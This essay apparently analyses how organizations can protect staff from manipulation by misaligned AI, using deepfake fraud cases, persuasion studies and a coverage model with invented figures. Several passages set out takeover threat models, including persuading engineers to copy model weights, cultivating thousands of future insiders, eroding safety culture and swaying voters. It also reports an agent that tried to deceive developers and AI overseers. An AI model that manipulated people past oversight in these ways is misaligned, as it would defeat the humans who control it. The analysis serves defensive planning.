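In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) also found that people can resist manipulation without identifying it. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. Those without help followed its slanted recommendations 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for those who were alerted when it was steering them. Yet 80 percent of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. A briefing beforehand did not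 significantly reduce compliance. Each of the five groups had only about 30 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Both experiments involved conversations, but an AI can also influence people through the text it drafts for them. The Transmitter describes a study in *Science Advances* in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes shifted toward the suggestions, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterward reduced this shift. An executive who accepts an assistant's wording for a release decision might be influenced in the same way.

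Practice is another option. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 participants played a game in which they took the role of an AI model going through training, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no particular reason, or recommended a hotel. Those who played the game had 42 percent lower odds of going along with the chatbot. The result was only just statistically significant, and the test took place in the same session as the game. Ho and colleagues cite studies of security training in which the gains disappeared within one to five months, so a company would probably have to repeat the exercise often.

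Distrust also makes people resist good advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct people's misconceptions about economics. When participants first read that the model was biased against their political party, the corrections changed their beliefs 28 percent less, and they became less willing to use AI this way again. Orchinik and Rand found that their milder warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, but they did not test whether it made people ignore accurate advice.

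### Security keys

Some measures can stop an attack even if the employee believes everything the attacker says. Each one leaves a different gap.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | A fake login page that collects passwords | A harmful act by someone who has logged in properly |
| Call-back on a known number | An impostor posing as a boss or colleague | A real boss whom an AI has persuaded |
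| Challenge question | An impostor who doesn't know a shared secret | An AI that has read the answer in someone's messages |
| Waiting period | Pressure to act immediately | A false belief that outlasts the delay |
| Written reason | An act that nobody else would have questioned | A reason that misleads the reader too |

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or holds against a phone to log in. It contains a secret code that never leaves the device. The website sends a random number, and the key uses the secret to produce a reply that is valid only for that site's address. A fake site has a different address, so any reply it gets won't work on the real one. The employee can't give the secret away either, because they don't know it.

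In 2018, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the company began requiring security keys in early 2017. Google supplied this result itself, and there was no control group, but it is far more impressive than a reduction of 1.7 percentage points. Keys are also cheap enough to give to everyone, so having one needn't reveal who has critical access.

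### The Arup fraud of 2024

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious, but after joining a video conference with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues, he put his doubts aside and made the transfers, according to Fortune (2024).

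The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that doesn't name the company, says the police believed the fraudster had generated the meeting in advance from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice. The figures on the screen could not respond to the employee. After giving him instructions, the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by text message. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million).

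The decisive mistake was treating the video meeting as confirmation of the message, when both came from the same person. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that the fraudster also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to seem more credible. A police inspector told the newspaper that subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors, so a boss who talks without pausing for questions may not seem odd.

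According to Business Insider, the employee discovered the fraud about a week later, when he contacted headquarters. Contacting headquarters before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss. A call-back rule requires employees to verify certain requests by calling a number from the company's directory, never one from the message. The rule should apply whoever is asking and whether or not the employee is suspicious. Employees then don't have to accuse a superior of being an impostor, because everyone knows the rule requires the call.

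Publicity about the fraud did not protect everyone. In May 2024, three months after the police made the Arup case public, an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong spent nearly half an hour in a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer, who told them to transfer almost HK$4 million.

### The Ferrari call of 2024

A similar attempt failed a few weeks later. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reports that a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender mentioned a big acquisition and asked for discretion. Then a caller who convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent phoned to ask for help with a confidential currency transaction.

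The executive noticed that the voice sounded slightly mechanical. The executive apologized for needing to identify the caller and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The executive asked the deciding question only after becoming suspicious, so a slightly better imitation might have succeeded. The company could avoid relying on suspicion by requiring a challenge for every unusual request for money or access, as with call-backs.

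A stranger was unlikely to know the book title, but an AI system that could read the two men's messages might have known it. People with critical access would do better to agree on a phrase in person and never type it. Hong Kong's police also advise asking a suspicious caller to turn their head while watching for flaws in the image. This may have worked in 2024, but it is likely to become less reliable every year as the software improves.

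Identity checks can't help if a request really comes from its apparent sender, such as the company's own AI assistant or a manager the assistant has persuaded.

### Waiting periods and written reasons

A waiting period gives people time to think again after someone has rushed them. The Hong Kong inspector said that fraudsters often claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their instructions, so victims don't ask for clarification. A rule that certain actions must wait until the next day removes the benefit of rushing people.

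A one-day delay would have helped in the Arup case only if somebody had used the day to check, because the employee had a week to reconsider and continued making transfers. Delays therefore work better when someone has to check the request. For example, the system could automatically notify a manager in another office, who has until the next morning to call the person making the request. Delays suit actions that can wait, such as copying a model's weights or paying a new account, but they shouldn't apply to shutting down a model.

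An organization can also require employees to give a written reason before they take a sensitive action. They would state what they are about to do, what evidence supports it and who first suggested it, including whether that was an AI system. There is little evidence that the writing itself makes people harder to manipulate. In one version of AI Watchdog, participants had to write a response to each alert, and they still followed 63 percent of the slanted recommendations, not significantly fewer than participants who had no help.

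Written reasons are more useful to investigators, who could use them to check whether several employees had acted on the same model's advice. The record also makes it harder for an employee to misremember, after a mistake, whose idea the action was.

### Services for people at high risk

Some governments offer extra protection to likely targets of foreign intelligence services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls them high-risk individuals, meaning people whose work or public status gives them access to, or influence over, sensitive information that could interest a hostile state. Its examples include politicians, journalists, academics and lawyers. The definition also seems to fit an engineer who can copy a powerful model's weights.

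The NCSC offers eligible people two voluntary services. One alerts them if the NCSC learns of an attack on personal accounts they have registered. The other blocks their personal devices from connecting to websites the NCSC knows to be malicious. Employers often neglect personal accounts and devices, but an attacker who can't get into a minister's work account may try the private one. A list of known malicious websites, however, offers little protection against an AI that sets up a new site for each target.

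In December 2024, after hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone networks, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued advice for "highly targeted" people in senior government and political posts. It told them to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, replace login codes sent by text message with security keys or similar methods, use a password manager and set a PIN with their phone company. This is sound advice, but encryption only stops others from reading a message in transit and doesn't prove who sent it. The impostor who posed as Marco Rubio in 2025 left messages on Signal, an encrypted app.

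Britain's "Think Before You Link" campaign comes closer to addressing manipulation. The country's protective security authority launched it in April 2021, when officials said fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British people on professional networks over five years. Typically, a supposed recruiter or consultant flatters the target, offers easy paid work and gradually asks for more sensitive information. The campaign asks people to recognize such profiles, realize the threat, report it to their security manager and remove the contact.

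In October 2023, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people online. The increase doesn't show that the campaign failed, because spies may have become more active or targets more willing to report them. No published trial seems to have compared people who saw the campaign with similar people who didn't. The phishing trials give reason to doubt that the advice to recognize fake profiles works well, especially now that an AI can create a believable profile of an engineer in minutes. The advice to report approaches is probably more valuable, because one wary person can then protect colleagues who noticed nothing.

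### Limits on contact with AI

None of these services limits what an employee hears from an AI system at work. A company can reduce the system's influence by limiting employees' contact with it, which would still help if monitoring or filtering the model failed.

The simplest limit is on personal data. The assistant that protected staff use could work without access to their calendars, private chats and personnel files, and could delete its memory of them after each task. It would then have less material for blackmail and fewer answers to challenge questions. But staff would have to explain their projects again every morning, and someone else would have to arrange their meetings. If this took each person ten minutes a day, 32 people would lose a little over five hours a day in total, which a company could easily bear. A staff of 2,000 would lose more than 330 hours, so it makes sense to apply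 the strictest limits only to the protected group.

Rotation limits how long a model can try to manipulate one person. Some banks require employees in sensitive posts to take two uninterrupted weeks of leave each year, because a fraud that needs daily attention is often discovered when someone else does the job. An AI company could similarly have a colleague take over an engineer's work with a model for two weeks. The colleague might question a habit the engineer had accepted, such as letting the model decide which warnings to ignore. Opening a new conversation with the same model is a much weaker form of rotation, since the new copy could have the same goal. The main drawback of rotation is that the colleague will know the work less well and may make mistakes unrelated to manipulation.

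Protected staff also need an adviser who has not been talking to the model. Unlike the second person under a two-person rule, the adviser wouldn't approve anything, but an engineer could call at any hour to ask whether something sounds right. The adviser must know enough to give a useful answer and must not put the question to the same model. Good advisers would be expensive, and they would need protection from manipulation too.

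Finally, staff should confirm an AI's claim from a second source when acting on a false claim could do great harm. If a model reports that a rival is about to release a dangerous system, or that a safety test is broken, the person deciding should look for evidence that the model did not produce or select. The Arup employee's messages and video calls looked like several sources but came from one fraudster. A summary, a chart and a log file produced by the same model are also a single source. Checking every claim this way would use up most of the time the assistant saves, so the rule has to cover only a few kinds of decision.

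Keeping people away from AI also creates safety risks. The student who exposed the malicious code in July 2026 had asked an AI chatbot for a second opinion before standing by his warning. An engineer without such help may miss a flaw that an honest model would have caught. Managers with a deadline will also be tempted to suspend any limit that slows their best people down. Restricting AI use for certain decisions is probably wiser than restricting it for the whole working day. An engineer could use the assistant freely to write code, but would decide without it whether to move the model's weights. This would keep most of the assistant's usefulness, although the model could still influence the decision through what it had told the engineer earlier.

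## How much of the threat passes through the protected group

Security keys, second approvers and limits on contact with AI protect only the people an organization has picked out, so they reduce the danger only if a misaligned AI needs those people. For example, an AI that wants a model's weights may need one of 32 engineers. But an AI trying to stop a government from regulating AI companies could work through voters, lobbyists and journalists, whom no security team has on a list.

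### The human help that different harms need

Some harms need a single act by someone with access. Others need an organization's cooperation for months or years, or broad public support.

| Human help needed | Examples | Who has to help | Does a defensible perimeter fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single act | Copying a model's weights; approving a dangerous DNA order | One person, or two under a two-person rule | Yes |
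| Sustained cooperation | Dismantling a laboratory's safety checks; staging a coup | Leaders and many subordinates | Partly |
| Broad support | Blocking AI regulation; handing most public decisions to AI systems | Very large numbers of voters, customers and workers | Hardly |

A perimeter works against single acts because the AI has to get past someone with access, unless it finds a flaw in the software. It works best when one organization controls the dangerous thing, as an AI company does with the weights of an unreleased model. DNA orders are harder to contain. Even if one supplier protects its reviewers perfectly, the AI may order from a competitor that doesn't, so the perimeter has to include every company that could make the sequence.

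A coup needs sustained cooperation from many more people than the protected group. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to help. An AI that had won over a general would still need the general's troops. Protecting generals and ministers makes a coup harder to start, but doesn't cover the hundreds of officers who decide whether to go along with one.

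If AI systems gain power with broad support, there may be no attack to stop and no request for a security officer to refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, while one that depends on oil revenue has less. If AI systems came to do most of the work and generate most of the tax revenue, governments might neglect their citizens without anyone having planned it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event.

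Whether gradual disempowerment belongs in the total depends partly on definition, because it doesn't require a misaligned AI or any manipulation. Excluding it raises the estimated share of the threat that the protected group covers. But a misaligned AI could speed the process up by persuading people that nothing is wrong, and that part is manipulation by any definition.

How much human help an AI needs also depends on what it can do for itself. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about AI systems that are only somewhat more persuasive than people, one reader asks what such an AI would do with power if it couldn't run civilization without humans. Another replies that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the introduction of robots, and take over once they could do the work. In that scenario, an engineer who copies the weights would only start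 a campaign that needs the cooperation of millions, but protecting the engineer could still prevent it.

### A simple model of coverage

Let *s* be the share of the total risk that would pass through the protected group if nobody protected it. Let *e* be the share of those attempts that protection stops, and *d* the share of stopped attempts that succeed later by another route. As a fraction of the original risk, what remains is

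(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *e*) + *sed*

The terms are the risk that never involved the group, the attempts on the group that succeed, and the stopped attempts that succeed elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 0.6, *e* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.25. The terms are then 40, 12 and 12 percent, so 64 percent of the risk remains even though the program stops four out of five attempts on the group.

The formula simplifies to 1 − *se*(1 − *d*), so a low *s*, a low *e* or a high *d* is enough on its own to keep the result close to 1. All the values in this table are invented.

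| Case | *s* | *e* | *d* | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 64% |
| Protection stops every attempt on the group | 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 | 55% |
| No stopped attempt succeeds elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 52% |
| All the risk passes through the group | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Little of the risk passes through the group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Protection is weak | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 91% |
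| Most stopped attempts succeed elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% |
| All three values are favorable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27% |

Raising the smallest of *s*, *e* and 1 − *d* by a given amount reduces risk the most. At the starting values, the smallest is *s*. Raising it by ten percentage points removes another 6 points of risk, while raising *e* or lowering *d* by as much removes 4.5 and 4.8 points respectively. If protection were weak, with *e* at 0.2, raising *e* by ten points would still remove 4.5 points of risk, but raising *s* by ten points would remove only 1.5.

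A company can't simply decide to raise *s*, and a higher *s* isn't always progress. Fixing a software flaw that an AI could have used is an improvement because it lowers the total risk, and *s* rises because a larger share of the remaining risk passes through people. But *s* can also rise because the protected staff have become easier to reach, which isn't an improvement.

The value of *d* depends heavily on what happens after someone refuses. If each further attempt by another route has a 5 percent chance of success, the AI has about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts, and about a 79 percent chance in 30. If the first refusal leads the company to switch the model off, *d* could be close to zero. So an engineer who refuses a suspicious request and tells nobody does much less good than one who also reports it.

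In July 2026, the Mythos 5 agent tried to fool an AI coding assistant as well as the human developers. It failed, so the incident is evidence that an AI will try several routes, but it doesn't show how often the alternatives work.

Nobody has measured *s*, *e* or *d*. A company could estimate them roughly by asking testers to get a harmless marked file out of its systems by any safe means. It would record how often the testers went through protected staff, how often the staff stopped them, and how often those who were stopped succeeded another way when allowed to continue. But the testers might not choose the same routes as a misaligned AI, and no company can run this kind of trial on an electorate.

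### Leaders who can waive the rules

An AI that can't persuade the engineers may have more success with the person who sets their rules. Forethought expects that chief executives of AI companies could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to the most powerful models by arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce legal liability. Heads of state could appeal to national security. Employees would find it hard to stop them. Forethought bases this on leaders' authority rather than on actual cases.

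*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls the leaders of AI companies "the first and most obvious targets". According to the post, they tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone else, are partial to things they helped create. This is plausible but untested. But executives also spend much of their time hearing pitches, and may have become good at refusing them.

People who can waive rules are harder to protect than engineers, because they can usually change the program that protects them. A chief executive, unlike an engineer, can cancel the rule about calling back on a known number and replace the security officer who objects. Rules help against a persuaded leader only if the leader can't waive them alone. Forethought recommends security that holds even against senior executives, and cites government oversight and technically enforced terms of service as safeguards that one person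 can't remove. It concedes that a powerful leader could dismantle many of the other safeguards.

An AI might also influence a leader without contacting them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* notes that an AI could target a decision-maker's close allies, constituents and social media. A minister might then hear the same false claim from a party colleague, an old friend and a local business owner, who all believe it. Calling them back would confirm that they had said it, but not that it was true.

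### Changes in an organization's culture

An AI could also weaken an organization's safety rules by manipulating people who have no critical access. In the slow attack that Dassanayake and colleagues describe, the AI builds an informal network of advocates who believe they are advancing safety while they erode the checks on the system. The researchers point out that a shift in the values of the people responsible for safety is much harder to undo than a technical flaw, which a company can patch.

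Suppose a laboratory has 200 researchers, 32 of them in the protected group, and an AI persuades 60 percent of the other 168 that a slow safety test is pointless. Then 101 of the 200 want to drop the test, a bare majority, even if all 32 protected researchers want to keep it. Laboratories rarely put safety tests to a vote, but managers notice what most of their staff complain about. The rules would get weaker even if the protected researchers kept following every one of them.

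It is uncertain how far an AI could shift opinion in this way. The effect of a single conversation mostly fades within months, but staff who use an assistant every day would talk to it again long before then. Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured the fading, suggest that real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI.

Giving all 200 researchers the full protection would lose the advantages of a targeted defense. The laboratory could instead make certain rules slow to change, for example by requiring agreement from someone outside the company and evidence that didn't come from the model. The 32 would then have time to object and someone to take their objections to.

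### Voters and customers

If an AI persuades enough of the public to oppose a safety law, a minister may repeal it despite being honest, well informed about phishing and aware of who is calling them. A country can't close this route and remain a democracy, because elected officials are supposed to respond to voters. Customers can put similar pressure on a company by moving to a competitor with fewer restrictions.

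AI seems able to change the minds of people who disagree with it. Among Hackenburg and colleagues' participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. But the researchers note that such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey and that platforms can restrict who contacts their users. They add that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

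An AI that already talks to half the population is in a much better position to shift public opinion than a highly persuasive one that has to find an audience. A rough calculation shows why. The lasting effect in the follow-up study was 1.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. If an AI had one such conversation with 5 percent of the public, average opinion would move by about 0.1 points. If it reached half the public, perhaps because they already used it as an assistant, the shift would be about 1 point, and repeated conversations might add to that. Average opinion isn't the same as votes, but a 0.1-point shift would matter only in an extremely close contest.

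AI persuasion could do damage without winning a vote. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) was an early attempt to think through what better persuasion technology would do to society. Kokotajlo expected gradual progress, improving defenses, and a decline, though not a massive one, in society's collective ability to work out what is true. Kokotajlo worried that even a modest decline would make it harder to notice and solve other problems, including the dangers of AI. In such a society, even officials who were well protected from manipulation would get worse advice.

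### People who gain access later

A list of people with critical access covers only those who have it now. An AI with enough time could befriend people before they get on the list. Human spies have done this. Soviet intelligence, for example, recruited Kim Philby in the 1930s, years before he rose to a senior post in British intelligence.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI seeking power would support many human proxies and concentrate on those who made progress. Suppose it formed close relationships with 10,000 computer science students, and 1 in 1,000 of them later got critical access at an AI company. It would then have ten friends with critical access, without having had to predict which students would get it. The other 9,990 relationships would have taken it very little effort, and this is where it differs most from a human spy.

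The plan is slow, and AI models go out of date much faster than people's careers advance. A model released this year might not be running when the students reach senior posts, and its successors might not share its goals. The danger is greater when the plan takes only a year or two, for instance with an employee who is about to be promoted. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also uses Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as evidence that ambitious people can engineer their own rise. It accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. An AI could use many proxies, but it might have to support a great many who failed before one succeeded, and some of those who failed would talk.

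*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues that a misaligned AI that couldn't take over directly would build a movement, whose followers would range from true believers to opportunists. Some of them might join through friends without ever having a suspicious conversation with an AI, so they would have no incriminating chat records. A company that refused to hire members of the movement would be judging people by their opinions, which would be unfair.

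A company can make early recruitment less useful by reassessing employees when they gain new access. It could ask a newly promoted engineer about close relationships with AI systems, pair them with an experienced colleague, and wait some months before giving them the most sensitive permissions.

### AI agents in protected posts

Companies and governments may also remove people from the perimeter by giving their jobs to AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues write that they face pressure to do so, because AI systems can work without rest and an organization that insists on close human oversight may lose out to one that doesn't. They add that governments may also prefer AI systems because, unlike officials, these systems wouldn't build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction.

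Those convictions are part of what keeps institutions safe. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people in their security forces, and that those people can question or refuse an order. Forethought regards human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Job descriptions don't include a guard's refusal to do something monstrous, so an organization that automates the job by working through its listed duties will probably not replace that check.

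An AI agent that approves requests may be no harder to fool than a person. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), every model tested got AI overseers to approve some requests they would otherwise have rejected.

In the model, automation lowers *s* because fewer routes to disaster pass through people. Suppose the group of 32 starts with *s* at 0.6, each post carries an equal part of the risk, and the company gives eight of the posts to agents no more trustworthy than the people they replace. Then *s* falls to 0.45, and the risk that remains after protection rises from 64 to 73 percent, even though the program for the other 24 people would look as successful as before.

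The total risk could instead fall if the agents resisted manipulation better than the people they replaced. An AI can't threaten an agent's family or blackmail it over an affair. But before counting automation as an improvement, a company would need strong evidence that its agents would refuse harmful requests, including those from copies of themselves. Meanwhile, it should keep posts on its list when agents take them over, so that it can see how much critical access is no longer held by people who could be interviewed, suspended or called at home.

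### Critical insiders or wide influence

Researchers who stress critical insiders argue that an AI would need to manipulate only a few people. Dassanayake and colleagues concentrate on employees of AI companies. Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, but it also warns that AI systems that only appeared loyal might help a coup succeed and then seize power themselves. An AI that encouraged a leader to attempt a coup could thus gain control of a country.

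With more capable AI, some harms that now need an organization's sustained cooperation may need only one or two people. Forethought argues that a leader could replace doubtful soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that much smaller groups will be able to cause targeted political disruption as hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos models spread. Protection could in theory cover these harms more fully, since there would be fewer people to guard, but several of those people would be leaders with the power to dismiss their guards.

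Those who stress wide influence think an AI may not need to influence anyone in particular. *partial value takeover without world takeover* suggests that AI systems with unusual values could shape the future by gradually changing what people care about. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that people could lose control even if every AI system did as it was told.

The most direct recent reply to the gradual scenarios is Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička objects that the scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People would notice what was happening and organize against it, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood's screenwriters did when they struck partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are now often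 skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation.

Jedlička is surely right that the public will not stay passive, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, arguing that companies that profit from AI can use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, and that states with AI-run police might put down unrest before it becomes effective. Jedlička also expects some people to side with the AI industry because their livelihoods depend on it. Mobilization could therefore strengthen both camps, and an AI trying to manipulate the public would have some allies it didn't need to persuade.

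The same resistance affects whether blocking an AI at one point just sends it elsewhere. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports the view of its author's friend that society, unlike software, notices new tricks and pushes back. If so, an AI that failed with a few insiders and turned to the public would be easier to notice than before, and *d* would be lower than it looks. But a quiet approach to an executive at an unprotected company would provoke no such reaction.

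Much of the disagreement is about how the total risk divides among the three kinds of harm. In this table, someone who worries about insiders puts 80 percent of the risk in single acts, while someone who worries about wide influence puts half of it in harms that need broad support. They agree about how well protection works against each kind. Again, every number is invented.

| Harms that need | *s* | *e* | *d* | Share of this risk that protection removes | Share of total risk: insider view | Share of total risk: wide-influence view |
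|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single act | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 58% | 80% | 20% |
| Sustained cooperation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Broad support | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1% | 5% | 50% |

After protection, 52 percent of the total risk remains on the insider view and 83 percent on the wide-influence view. Even on the wide-influence view, about 70 percent of the reduction comes from preventing single acts, so people who hold either view have reason to start by protecting the engineers who can copy weights and the reviewers who release DNA orders.

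They would disagree about what to fund next. If better protection could stop 90 percent of attempts at single acts instead of 80 percent, it would remove another 5.8 points of total risk on the insider view but only 1.4 on the wide-influence view, so the person who holds the wide-influence view would probably rather spend the money on protecting the public.
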